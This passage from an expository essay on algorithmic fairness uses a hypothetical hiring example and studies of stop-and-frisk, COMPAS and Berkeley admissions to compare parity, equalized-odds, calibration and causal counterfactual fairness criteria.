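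*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) measures both effects in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they suspect that the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people.

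When the researchers controlled for nearly everything that officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. But one of those controls was whether the officer had reported "furtive movements", which correlates with race and poorly predicts who has a weapon. Controlling for it assumes that it is a good reason for a frisk.

The researchers' solution was to replace the list with a single number. They used all the recorded facts, including race, to estimate each person's chance of having a weapon, and then compared people for whom that chance was the same. If X stands for the recorded facts and Y for the outcome that matters, the requirement is

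D ⊥ A | μ(X), where μ(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

A decision may use any fact about a person, but only as far as it helps to predict Y, which here is whether the person has a weapon. On this comparison, stopped Black and Hispanic people had about twice the odds of being frisked that stopped white people had. The gap is larger than in the raw figures because stopped white people were more likely to have a weapon. An estimated 2.7% of them had one, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black people and 1.7% of stopped Hispanic people.

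The same method exposes the employer who hires only from the west. If certified applicants from both sides of the city are equally likely to do the job well, they all have the same μ, and the method compares 95% of certified Blues with 5% of certified Greens.

A regression with many controls may still be the right way to test whether officers used race directly. The researchers also created artificial records in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. The regression correctly showed almost no effect of race, while the comparison at equal risk showed odds of being frisked 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for minorities. The odds differed because the simulated officers relied on poor reasons for frisking that applied more often to some groups.

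Officers may also have good reasons that they did not record. The disparity persisted when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and finding a weapon. Another possible defence is that frisks deter crime more in some places than in others. Controlling for location reduced the ratio for Hispanic people from 1.9 to 1.6 and left the ratio for Black people at 2.0. But controlling for location treats it as a permitted variable again, which someone has to justify.

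The method works best when a decision has one clear purpose and reliable records show whether it succeeded. Few employers have both. Auditors may also have to guess which group people belong to from their names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that controls for demographics and neighbourhood reduced the measured racial gaps in prices, and that guessing people's race distorted the remaining gaps. Compared with results from self-reported race, the estimated gap was larger for Black people and closer to zero for Asian people.

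### Comparing applicants who are truly qualified

Qualification itself is an obvious candidate for the permitted variable, since the employer wants to find qualified applicants. Suppose again that 80% of certified and 20% of uncertified applicants would do the job well, whether Blue or Green, and that the employer has 900 posts and hires everyone with a certificate. This satisfies parity given the certificate but not parity given qualification, because the employer hires 480 of the 560 qualified Blues (86%) and only 240 of the 380 qualified Greens (63%).

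The certificate is equally good evidence for both groups, but the employer overlooks qualified Greens more often because far more Greens have no certificate. In both groups, one in five people without a certificate is qualified, so the employer overlooks 140 qualified Greens and 80 qualified Blues.

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, rules this out. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires equal chances only among the qualified. An employer does not know which applicants are qualified, so to follow either version it has to adjust applicants' chances based on what it can observe about them. Of the rules that satisfy equalized odds, the second column of figures in the table describes the one that fills the 900 posts with the most expected successes.

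| | Hire everyone certified | Best rule with equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Blues hired | 100% | 80% |
| Certified Greens hired | 100% | 100% |
| Uncertified Blues hired | 0% | 3% |
| Uncertified Greens hired | 0% | 16% |
| Qualified Blues hired | 86% | 69% |
| Qualified Greens hired | 63% | 69% |
| Unqualified Blues hired | 27% | 24% |
| Unqualified Greens hired | 10% | 24% |
| Hired Blues who succeed | 80% | 79% |
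| Hired Greens who succeed | 80% | 64% |
| Expected successes | 720 | 648 |

This rule reduces the employer's expected successes by 72 and violates parity given the certificate. Most of the change in qualified applicants' chances comes from hiring fewer qualified Blues. The share of qualified Greens hired rises by only six percentage points, because the employer cannot tell which uncertified Greens are qualified and mostly hires unqualified ones.

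### The conflict with calibration

When the employer hires everyone with a certificate, 80% of the people hired in each group succeed, and 20% of the people rejected in each group would have succeeded. The decision therefore indicates the same chance of success for a Blue as for a Green. Barocas and colleagues call this condition sufficiency and show that it is essentially the same as calibration within groups. The rule with equalized odds does not meet this condition, since 79% of the Blues hired under it succeed, compared with only 64% of the Greens.

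No cleverer rule could avoid this. Let b be a group's base rate, t the chance that a qualified applicant gets a job, and f the chance that an unqualified one does. Then

share of hires who succeed = t × b ÷ (t × b + f × (1 − b))

Equalized odds makes t and f the same for Blues and Greens, but b is 0.56 for Blues and 0.38 for Greens, so the share of hires who are qualified must differ between the groups. An employer can satisfy equalized odds and also equalize these shares only if the groups have equal base rates or the employer never hires an unqualified person.

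Barocas and colleagues point out that ordinary machine learning tends to produce calibrated scores without special effort, provided people's groups can be inferred from the data. Requiring calibration therefore changes little in practice, but under equalized odds an employer usually can't use its most accurate predictions.

In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to any test that sorts people by their eventual outcomes. As in Hedden's rooms, error rates can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same standard. In the hiring example, any applicant with an 80% chance of success met the standard, while those with a 20% chance did not.

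The objection is a strong argument against inferring the employer's bias from the gap between 63% and 86%, but the figures are still useful. Barocas and colleagues value them because they show whom an employer's mistakes harm, and because publishing them gives employers a reason to collect better data. Here they reveal 140 qualified Greens whom a better test might find. Finding them would help Greens more than hiring uncertified Greens at random, and the employer would not have to turn away certified Blues to equalise a statistic.

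### Biased performance records

So far Y has meant whether someone would do the job well, but an employer has only records, such as a supervisor's ratings. These can be biased in the same way as the examiners who failed skilled Greens. Suppose supervisors would recognise all of the good Blues but only half of the good Greens, and in each group an employer hires 80% of those who would get a good rating and 10% of the others. This satisfies equalized odds if Y is the rating, but a good Blue has an 80% chance of a job and an equally good Green has a 45% chance.

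Anyone who lets a decision depend on the ratings also lets it depend on the supervisors' prejudice. Calibration does not prevent this, because a model that accurately predicts biased ratings is calibrated to them. In the abstract for *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warns that designers will entrench the bias in their data unless they carefully define and measure what they are predicting, and that imposing a popular fairness formula generally cannot fix this. Barocas and colleagues think it may be right to stop using the model if people cannot agree on an adequate target.

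An employer that has hired only certified applicants also has no record showing that a fifth of uncertified applicants would have succeeded, so it cannot calculate the 86% and 63% in the example. It would have to hire some of them to find out, or assume they resemble people it has seen elsewhere.

These problems are smaller when an outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a frisk finds a weapon. Sales figures depend less on opinion than ratings do, though a manager can bias them too by giving Greens the worst territories.

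### What an audit can establish

Even with an agreed list of permitted variables and accurate records, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an employer satisfies parity of treatment when a permitted variable is continuous, like a finely graded test score. Shah and Peters (2018) prove a severe limit on what any statistical test can do in this case in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*.

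An auditor's test flags a violation when the records look too unlikely to have come from a rule that satisfies parity. The test is valid at the 5% level if it would flag any such rule, however strange, at most 5% of the time. Shah and Peters prove that a valid test also flags rules that violate parity at most 5% of the time, however large the violation is and however many applicants the auditor can examine. The test is therefore no better at detecting violations than flagging 5% of employers at random.

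Suppose a Blue with 71.3 points gets a job and a Green with 71.2 does not. The employer can say that its rule distinguishes between those scores. Comparing more pairs can't rule this out, because no two applicants have exactly the same score, so an erratic enough rule could account for every case. For example, hiring might depend on distant decimal places of the score that happen to differ between Blues and Greens. Such a rule would be absurd, but it would satisfy parity given the score, so a test that is valid for every possible rule has to allow for it.

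Parity of outcome, by contrast, can be tested. An auditor can shuffle the labels "Blue" and "Green" among the applicants many times and see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Parity given the certificate can also be tested, because the auditor can do the same separately for certified and uncertified applicants. The theorem requires only that the permitted variable be continuous, so it still applies when the decision is to hire or reject and there are only two groups.

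Rounding scores into bands makes a test possible, but it can produce false alarms through small-scale omitted-variable bias, because it ignores differences within each band. If an auditor puts everyone with 70 to 79 points in one band, and the Blues in it average 77 while the Greens average 72, a decision-maker who prefers higher scores regardless of group will appear to favor Blues.

Shah and Peters offer a test that works if the auditor can use an applicant's score to estimate well enough their chance of being hired and their chance of being Green. Suppose that at 70 points the employer hires 40% of applicants, and 30% of applicants are Green. The test counts being hired as 1 and being rejected as 0, and being Green as 1 and being Blue as 0. For each applicant, it subtracts the estimated chances from these values and multiplies the two differences. The product is (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) =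 0.42 for a Green with 70 points who is hired, and (0 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = −0.28 for one who is rejected. Under parity, these products average zero across all applicants. An average clearly below zero suggests that Greens do worse than Blues with the same scores.

That average can also be zero when Greens do better at low scores and worse at high ones. A similar reversal appears in the New York data, where officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but high-risk Hispanic people less often than high-risk Black people. An auditor should therefore look at several ranges of scores, not just one overall number.

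The theorem does not apply if the auditor already knows what share of applicants at each score is Green, as an experimenter would after randomly assigning names to fictitious CVs. It also does not rule out a test that compares Blues and Greens with nearly equal scores, if the auditor assumes that small differences in score make only small differences to anyone's chances. Dwork and colleagues' condition of individual fairness requires employers to satisfy this assumption, so a regulator who imposed the condition would also make parity of treatment easier to check.

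### Job-relatedness

Someone has to decide which differences between applicants a decision may use. A common standard allows a variable if it measures something the job requires. In 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, even though having a diploma had little to do with how well people worked.

Jung and colleagues reduce the case to a simple model. The company promotes nobody without a diploma, and a worker with one has a chance of promotion equal to their rank in experience, from 0 to 1. If 70% of white workers and 30% of Black workers have diplomas, and experience is the same in both groups, the company promotes 35% of white workers and 15% of Black workers. An auditor who treats both experience and the diploma as permitted grounds for promotion finds no gap, while one who permits only experience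 finds a gap of 20 points. Controlling for the diploma assumes that the company was entitled to require it.

Relevance to the job is a matter of degree, however. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every variable predicts performance at least slightly, probably including the diploma. A standard that allows any variable with some predictive value would therefore exclude almost nothing. The legal idea of business necessity is one attempt at a stricter standard. Comparing people with the same predicted performance is another, since a weak predictor can then justify only a small difference in treatment.

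A variable that is relevant to one decision can also affect another decision that should not depend on it. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) describe an employer and a seller of household goods competing to show an advertisement to the same person. Suppose the seller wins the space for 60% of new parents and 10% of other people. Then the job advertisement reaches 40% of new parents and 90% of equally qualified others. The seller has good reason to consider parenthood, and the employer may not know who is a parent, but new parents still hear about fewer jobs. An audit of the employer that compares only races and sexes could miss this.

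### Responsibility

On another view, a difference between applicants should count only if they can fairly be held responsible for it. Barocas and colleagues describe three views of equality of opportunity, which suggest different answers about which differences may count. The narrow view allows all current differences in qualifications. The middle view excludes those that past injustice explains. The broad view concerns society as a whole, and Barocas and colleagues link it to parity of outcome, under which no differences may count. They regard these links between moral views and fairness formulas as loose.

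The middle list is hard to draw up because a single variable usually mixes things people are responsible for with things they are not. A certificate, for example, reflects both hard work and good teaching, and an employer would have to estimate how much each contributed.

The standard also conflicts with job-relatedness when the stakes are high. A surgeon who trained at a poor hospital may not be to blame for operating badly, but the patient is still at risk. Responsibility seems a better guide to who should receive training, and who should pay for it, than to who should operate.

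Under a narrower version, which considers the decision-maker's responsibility instead of the applicant's, an institution may not rely on a difference that it helped to create. If Berkeley had discouraged women from some departments, a judgement about the university as a whole could not take department into account. The rule would also exclude supervisors' ratings if the supervisors were biased. This version is easier to apply because an investigator can examine one institution's conduct without reconstructing every applicant's life.

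### Social convention

The reader in the online discussion thought that the choice of allowable variables was mainly a social or legal matter. A bank can consider applicants' income without causing a scandal, but it would probably cause one by considering their eye colour. Setting the list of variables by convention is practical because lenders and employers can know it before anyone audits them and cannot extend it afterwards to excuse a disparity.

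But conventions change, often because people decide that the old ones were unjust. As Barocas and colleagues recount, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. A few years earlier, a lender who did so could have called it normal practice. Lenders can learn from convention which practices others will tolerate, but critics of a convention need some other standard to argue from.

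The standards lead to the same decision about eye colour but to different ones in harder cases, such as neighbourhood. Suppose people who live in the west of the city, near the employer, arrive on time more often. Neighbourhood then predicts punctuality, which the job requires, but few Greens may have had much choice about living in the east. Before putting neighbourhood on the list, the employer could ask applicants whether they can reach work by eight. A Green with a reliable car could say yes, and a Blue who lives nearby but has to take a child to school at eight could say no.

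## What it means for a protected attribute to cause a decision

An employer that leaves neighbourhood off its list because few Greens could choose where to live is reasoning about causes. Neither parity requires such reasoning. Both are facts about frequencies, so an auditor can check them by counting applicants and hires, without knowing why the groups fare differently. Many writers think discrimination depends instead on what caused the employer's decision. In 1996 a US federal appeals court said that the question in employment-discrimination cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had stayed the same.

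Comparing hiring rates can give the wrong answer to that question. Some US states forbid employers to discriminate against people with past convictions. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, imagine an employer who hires 6% of the applicants with a conviction and 5% of those without one, which looks fair. But 99% of the men and only 1% of the women have convictions, and the employer prefers men. It hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one, and 1% of women with a conviction and 5% of women without one. If an experimenter could assign convictions at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of the people who got one and 12.5% of the people who did not. Comparing men with men and women with women would reveal the problem here, but only because the records include sex, and records often omit the factor that matters.

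Predictions can also fail a parity criterion even though the protected attribute has no effect on them. Ritov and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts accidents from driving records. Bad drivers have more accidents, and accidents cause disabilities, so disabled drivers have worse records on average and the insurer's predictions fail equalized odds. But being disabled does not affect anyone's prediction, so a good driver who is disabled is not penalized.

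### Three paths to a job

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. Suppose the employer starts from the certificate rule, which gives everyone a 10% chance of a job and adds 40 percentage points for a certificate. The employer now adds 10 points for living in the west of the city, which has no bearing on the work, and 5 points for being Blue. Only 30% of Greens earn a certificate, compared with 60% of Blues, because Greens have worse schools. Only 30% of Greens live in the west, compared with 90% of Blues, because housing is segregated. The employer hires 48% of Blues and 25% of Greens. The causal graph has three paths from group to decision.

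| Path | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| group → decision | 5 points |
| group → certificate → decision | 40 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 12 points |
| group → neighbourhood → decision | 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6 points |
| All paths | 23 points |

Nabi and Shpitser read the court's question as being about the direct path alone. To answer it for Greens, give them the 5 points for being Blue but leave their certificates and neighbourhoods as they are. The employer would then hire 30% of them instead of 25%. In symbols, the direct effect is

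E[D(Blue, M(Green))] − E[D(Green)]

where M(Green) stands for the certificates and neighbourhoods that applicants have as Greens. The contributions add up exactly because the employer adds points separately for each thing. If it instead gave 10 extra points to certified Blues only, the direct effect would be 3 points at the Greens' rate of certification and 6 points at the Blues' rate.

An employer that stopped adding points for being Blue would be blind and would pass the court's test. It would still hire 43% of Blues and 25% of Greens, and 6 points of that 18-percentage-point gap would come from a preference for the west that has nothing to do with the job. Anyone who objects to this effect needs a condition that covers more than the direct path.

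### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, cover all the paths. On their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, including everything that belonging to it would have changed in their life. Formally,

P(D[A←a] = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D[A←a′] = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Here X is what the employer knows about the applicant, and D[A←a′] is the decision the applicant would have received as a member of group a′. Both sides describe the same applicant, whereas parity of treatment compares different people.

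To calculate the right-hand side, we need a causal model that includes background factors, which group membership does not influence. Suppose everyone has a persistence rank that would be the same in either group, and the top 60% of Blues and the top 30% of Greens earn certificates. Under the plain certificate rule, an uncertified Green has a 10% chance of a job.

1. Infer the background factors from what is known. This applicant is somewhere in the bottom 70% for persistence.
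2. Change the applicant's group to Blue.
3. Work out what follows. Three sevenths of the people in the bottom 70% would have earned a certificate as Blues, so the applicant's chance would have been about 27%.

The certificate rule is therefore not counterfactually fair. If the employer sees only certificates, the only counterfactually fair rule is a lottery that gives everyone the same chance. Certified Greens would also have been certified if they had been Blue, so certified Greens and certified Blues need the same chance. Half of the certified Blues would have had no certificate if they had been Green, so uncertified Greens need that chance too. Uncertified Blues would also have had no certificate if they had been Green, so they need the same chance as uncertified Greens.

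An employer that could see everyone's rank could do better by hiring the most persistent 28% of each group, which means 93% of certified Greens and 47% of certified Blues. This rule satisfies counterfactual fairness and parity of outcome but not parity of treatment given the certificate.

Kusner and colleagues took a similar approach with records of 21,790 American law students. They modelled each student's admission test score and earlier grades as the sum of an effect of race, an effect of sex and a remainder, then predicted first-year grades from the remainders. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all of these variables and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The loss of accuracy is small, but it is hard to interpret because Kusner and colleagues believe first-year grades are themselves biased by race and sex.

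The method in "Counterfactual Fairness" needs to know each student's race to subtract its effect. The paper shows why with an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also tend to prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively, an insurer that ignores race will overcharge them. An insurer that knows a driver's race can work out how much a red car indicates about that driver.

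Counterfactual fairness is demanding. A lender that knew exactly who would default would still violate it if prejudiced employers had made some borrowers poorer and so more likely to default. It can also seem wrong, as in an example from Ritov and colleagues in which a church rejects a charismatic atheist who wants to be a priest. The decision is counterfactually unfair because he would have got the job as a Christian, but few people would expect the church to hire him.

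### Is counterfactual fairness just parity of outcome?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. A counterfactually fair rule relies on background factors, so if these are independent of group, every group must have the same selection rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for a simple model of Berkeley admissions in which no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the rest of the process. In that model, the unequal overall admission rates are enough to show that admissions were not counterfactually fair, even if every department treated men and women alike.

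Rosenblatt and Witter also claim the converse, that anyone can turn a rule with equal selection rates into a counterfactually fair one. Their proof treats the rule's own output as the background factor. Since the output has the same distribution in every group, it meets their requirement that background factors be independent of group.

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, disputes both directions in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates when the rule uses only background factors that are independent of group, but not in general. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, show why with an example. In one county, Christians are younger than Muslims because of patterns of migration and work. A decision based on age will affect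 the two groups at different rates. But changing a person's religion would not change their age, so the decision is counterfactually fair with respect to religion.

Silva's objection to the converse is more fundamental. Suppose an employer hires the 28% of Blues and the 28% of Greens with the highest exam marks for their group, so selection rates are equal. Whether the rule is counterfactually fair depends on whether a Green near the top of the Greens would also have been near the top of the Blues. If people would keep their rank, the rule is fair, but if their ranks in the two groups are unrelated, a Green who was hired would have had only a 28% chance of being hired as a Blue. The employer's records would look the same in both cases. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not distinguish them, because it would reveal each person's mark in only one group.

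Silva is right about the definition. The proof of the converse shows that someone can invent a causal model in which the rule is fair, but not that the rule is fair to real applicants. Rosenblatt and Witter themselves find that keeping applicants in order within each group, as this employer does, can conflict with counterfactual fairness under some causal models. Their result still matters because many applications assume the special case Silva describes. In those applications, unequal selection rates prove that a rule violates counterfactual fairness, but equal rates are proof that it satisfies the condition only if the untestable assumptions about ranks are correct.

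### Allowing some paths

Few employers would agree to ignore a certificate just because group membership affects who earns one. Path-specific fairness lets someone label each path as fair or unfair. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. If all paths are labelled unfair, this becomes counterfactual fairness. According to Nilforoshan and colleagues, counterfactual fairness is one of the constraints that usually lead to rules that nobody in a broad class of decision-makers would choose.

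Suppose the path through the certificate is fair and the other two are not. The employer must then drop the points for being Blue and for living in the west. This returns it to the certificate rule, and so to parity of treatment given the certificate. Labelling paths as fair or unfair therefore has much the same effect as listing the variables the employer may use.

One condition can still hold while the other fails. Suppose the employer keeps the 10 points for living in the west but gives every Green 6 points to compensate. If neighbourhood does not depend on certification, certified applicants in both groups have a 59% chance on average, so parity of treatment holds. But a certified Green who lives in the west has a 66% chance, while a certified Blue who lives there has 60%. The two unfair effects cancel only on average. Kusner and colleagues want a condition on individuals because an average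 effect of zero could conceal strong discrimination against half of the applicants and in favour of the other half.

Analysing causal paths can also separate the fair and unfair parts of a single variable. Suppose examiners take 10 marks off every Green applicant's interview score, and the rest of the score reflects skill. A list of permitted variables can only include or exclude the whole score. Chiappa and Gillam would add the 10 marks back and use the corrected score. They criticise an earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser, which averages over such variables and so ignores how well each applicant did. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of 10 marks, which the employer gets from its causal model.

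### Holding allowed variables fixed

The test in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) suits a regulator who does not want to model how society produces certificates. It requires a causal model only of the decision-maker's software, which the regulator can run. A bank, for example, asks the regulator to approve certain allowed variables, such as salary. The system is fair if changing any applicant's sensitive attributes, while the allowed variables keep their actual values, never changes the decision. Keeping only the probability of the decision the same is not enough.

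In the hiring example, with the certificate as an allowed variable, the regulator would change "Green" to "Blue" in an applicant's file and run the software again. This would expose the points for being Blue but not the points for living in the west, because the software reads the address from the file and changing the group leaves the address the same. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a separate check for proxies. Once the regulator knows the allowed variables, the other inputs must reveal nothing more about sensitive attributes, up to a small tolerance. Neighbourhood reveals far more than this tolerance allows. A system that passes this check with zero tolerance also has parity of treatment given the allowed variables, because nothing else it uses differs between the groups.

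The regulator also needs to know how the bank prepares its inputs. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a bank converts salaries into its own units and replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so an approved variable secretly records sex.

Allowing another variable can turn a fair system into an unfair one. Suppose the software treats women as having low salaries and low impulsivity, treats men as having high values of both, and approves a loan if salary is high or impulsivity is low, so everybody gets a loan. If salary becomes an allowed variable, the regulator has to hold a woman's salary at "low" while changing her sex, which changes her impulsivity to "high", and the software rejects her. The two stereotypes had cancelled each other out, and holding one constant exposes the other. It is debatable whether this is a useful warning or a false alarm, since no actual applicant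 is worse off.

### How much an allowed path may carry

Once the certificate path is fair, path-specific fairness doesn't limit how much weight the employer gives to certificates. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) propose a limit for predictions of an outcome. If the legal concept of "business necessity" justifies using a path, the path's effect on the prediction should equal its effect on the real outcome. Otherwise, the path should have no effect on the prediction.

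Suppose again that 80% of certified and 20% of uncertified workers succeed. The certificate path then creates a gap of 60 × 0.3 = 18 points between the actual success rates of Blues and Greens. If business necessity covers this path, the average predicted chances of success should also differ by 18 points. A model that overestimates the value of certificates, predicting 90% success with one and 10% without, would create a gap of 24 points and fail. Neighbourhood does not affect success, so its path should add nothing to the predicted gap, whether or not business necessity covers it.

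If no path is justified, predictions must satisfy statistical parity, which is parity of outcome applied to predictions. If every path is justified, the requirement is predictive parity, which Barocas and colleagues call sufficiency. Under predictive parity, people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of success whatever their group. Plečko and Bareinboim treat the two requirements as ends of a spectrum, and the choice of justified paths determines the position between them.

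They tested the idea on COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, using records from Broward County, Florida. They imagined a court that allowed predictions to reflect differences in age and sex between racial groups but barred any effect of race, whether direct or through criminal records. By their estimates, COMPAS's predictions for white and non-white defendants differed by about 17 points. About 6 points were direct, 8 came through criminal records and 4 reflected age and sex, so COMPAS failed the court's standard both directly and through records. For actual reoffending, the direct effect was close to zero and the effect through records was 5 points.

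A single prediction still cannot satisfy both parities when groups differ in the outcome. In the COMPAS data, moving towards one meant moving away from the other. The method gives a reason to stop at a particular point between them, provided people can agree on which paths are justified. Plečko and Bareinboim describe their own choice for COMPAS as arbitrary. The limit also applies only to predictions, not to what an employer does with them. An employer that hired everyone with a predicted chance above 50% would turn an 18-point gap in predictions into a 30-point gap in hiring.

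### Causal equal protection

Di Bello and colleagues wanted to keep what is appealing about equal error rates without the counterexamples, such as Hedden's rooms, in which error rates differ although group has no influence on anyone's treatment. Their principle, causal equal protection, concerns criminal trials. Let C be conviction and Y guilt, and let r(a) be the risk of conviction for an innocent person in group a:

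r(a) = P(C = 1 | do[A = a, Y = 0])

Here "do" means setting group and guilt by intervention while leaving the rest of the causal model unchanged. The principle requires r(a) to be the same for every group, so that innocent people face the same risk of conviction whatever group an intervention puts them in. Because the formula fixes guilt, it excludes any effect of group on the verdict that passes through what the defendant did.

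The principle depends on whether the evidence is a cause or an effect of the fact to be proved. A footprint at a crime scene is an effect of the crime, while a violent childhood, if it makes crime more likely, is a cause. If poverty exposes people to violence, the principle forbids a court from treating that exposure as evidence of guilt, because doing so puts innocent poor people at greater risk of conviction. It allows footprint evidence even if shoe size differs between groups.

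Di Bello and colleagues leave open how far the argument extends beyond trials, but the hiring example suggests what it would imply for employers. If the certificate comes from a course that makes people competent, it is a cause of competence, so fixing competence still leaves 60% of Blues and 30% of Greens with certificates, and the certificate rule fails. If people get the certificate by passing an unbiased test of skills they already have, the rule passes. This difference is strange for an employer, because courses and tests can be equally good evidence of who will do the job well. The principle seems to fit trials better, since a verdict concerns something that has already happened.

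It does permit group-conscious corrections. If segregation puts innocent Black people near crime scenes more often, Di Bello and colleagues would let a court offset this effect by giving less weight to eyewitness evidence against Black defendants. The equalised rule makes a similar correction when examiners are biased against Greens.

### Can race change while all else stays the same?

All these conditions imagine a person whose race or sex is different. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object that race and sex are not traits that can be changed on their own. On their view, a society makes race what it is through the schools, neighbourhoods and treatment that go with it. If an applicant's race changes but all of those stay the same, the only thing left to change is something like skin colour, which is not what people mean by race.

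Jessica's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard…* quotes Hu's example of Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart could be a student with a 3.7 at the same school, one with a 3.9 there, to allow for the gap in grades between Black and white students, or one with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. An employer might treat Jamal the same as one of these students and worse than another, and the data don't identify which comparison is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise points out that to apply counterfactual fairness, someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

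Sometimes it is impossible, even in principle, to change a protected attribute while keeping everything else the same. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a woman who is attracted to women. If she were a man, either her sexual orientation or the sex she is attracted to would have to change.

One reply is that researchers can manipulate what an employer perceives, as in résumé experiments that send out identical applications under names suggesting different races. Kusner and colleagues describe this as an intervention on one aspect of race. They regard "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many narrower changes that may each be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva adds that the complexity of race does not rule out that some aspect of it can be a cause. Di Bello and colleagues instead suggest representing group membership by the strength of the arrows between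 other variables, rather than as a separate variable in the graph.

The reply about perception works well for the direct path. An employer who calls Greg and ignores Jamal when their applications are otherwise identical has responded to the name, and the experiment shows this without requiring us to imagine Jamal with a different childhood. But the reply does not help with the paths through certificates and neighbourhoods, which began long before the employer saw a name. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to counterfactual fairness than to the court's question.

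Even identifying the direct path requires deciding what counts as part of race. A commenter on Jessica's post describes an employer that bans afros and would discipline a white worker with one just as readily as a Black worker. Race has no direct effect here if hairstyle is part of "everything else", but the ban is direct discrimination if hairstyle is part of race. An experiment can measure how the employer reacts to a hairstyle, but it can't determine which description is right.

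### Which paths are fair?

With a good model and enough data, causal methods can show how much of a gap between groups comes through each causal path, and can expose employers whose opposing preferences cancel out in the totals. But these methods rely on assumptions that the records alone can't confirm. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data but disagree about what would have happened to a particular person, and that no experiment could determine which set is correct.

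Even a perfect causal model would not determine which paths from a protected attribute to a decision are impermissible. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says that this depends on ethical standards and context. For example, Nabi and Shpitser think a path from sex through a fitness test may be fair for a construction job but not for an accounting job.

In the Berkeley admissions case, Chiappa and Gillam consider the causal path through choice of department fair. Kusner and colleagues agree if applicants controlled that choice, even if their cultural background influenced it. Barocas and colleagues suggest that some departments deterred women from applying, which would split the path into one through women's interests and another through the university's conduct. A survey of applicants might help measure each.

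However, a path can be unfair even when it runs through free choice. Di Bello and colleagues imagine people whose culture leads them to avoid the "rat race" and live on less. Nobody has wronged them, but a court that treated low income as evidence of guilt would still put them at greater risk of wrongful conviction. An employer has a better reason to consider a certificate than a court has to consider income. But if Greens earn fewer certificates partly because of poor schools and partly because more of them prefer other trades, someone still has to decide whether the employer should make up for either cause.

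## Equalising outcomes without looking at the protected attribute

An employer who wants to make up for the Greens' poor schools could hire 70% of certified Greens and 40% of certified Blues, but it would have to know each applicant's group. Many employers would rather use one formula that ignores group, because it seems fairer or because the law restricts separate standards. If the employer's files contain only certificates, the only such formula that equalises selection rates is a lottery. To do better than a lottery, the employer needs other information that differs between Blues and Greens, and has to use it in a way that favours Greens.

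### Training with the attribute, deciding without it

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines a family of methods that find such rules automatically. An employer who wanted to hire women and men at equal rates might use one as follows.

1. Collect records of past applicants, including their sex, other features such as work experience, and whether the employer hired them.
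2. Have a computer search for a formula that predicts the past decisions from the other features.
3. Use the past applicants' sex to reject or penalise any formula that would select women and men at very different rates.
4. Apply the chosen formula to new applicants without giving it their sex.

Step 3 usually relies on an approximation. A selection rate is awkward to optimise directly because it changes only when someone crosses the cut-off, so many of these methods instead reduce the correlation between sex and the formula's predictions. Others alter the records before training, for example by relabelling some rejected women as hired.

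The finished formula is blind, but the search that set its weights used everyone's sex.

### Work experience and hair length

Lipton and colleagues tried one of these methods on 2,000 simulated applicants, about half of them women. The men averaged 11 years of work experience and the women 5. Women also had longer hair on average, but the simulated employer had hired on experience alone. An applicant's chance of being hired rose from about 5% with nine years of experience to 88% with eleven.

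Without the constraint, the learned rule selected applicants by experience. It matched 96% of the employer's decisions in the test data, and women's selection rate was 26% of men's. With the constraint, women's selection rate rose to 105% of men's, but the rule matched only 74% of the employer's decisions. The constrained rule raised women's selection rate by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with at least 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and accepted some long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired without the constraint.

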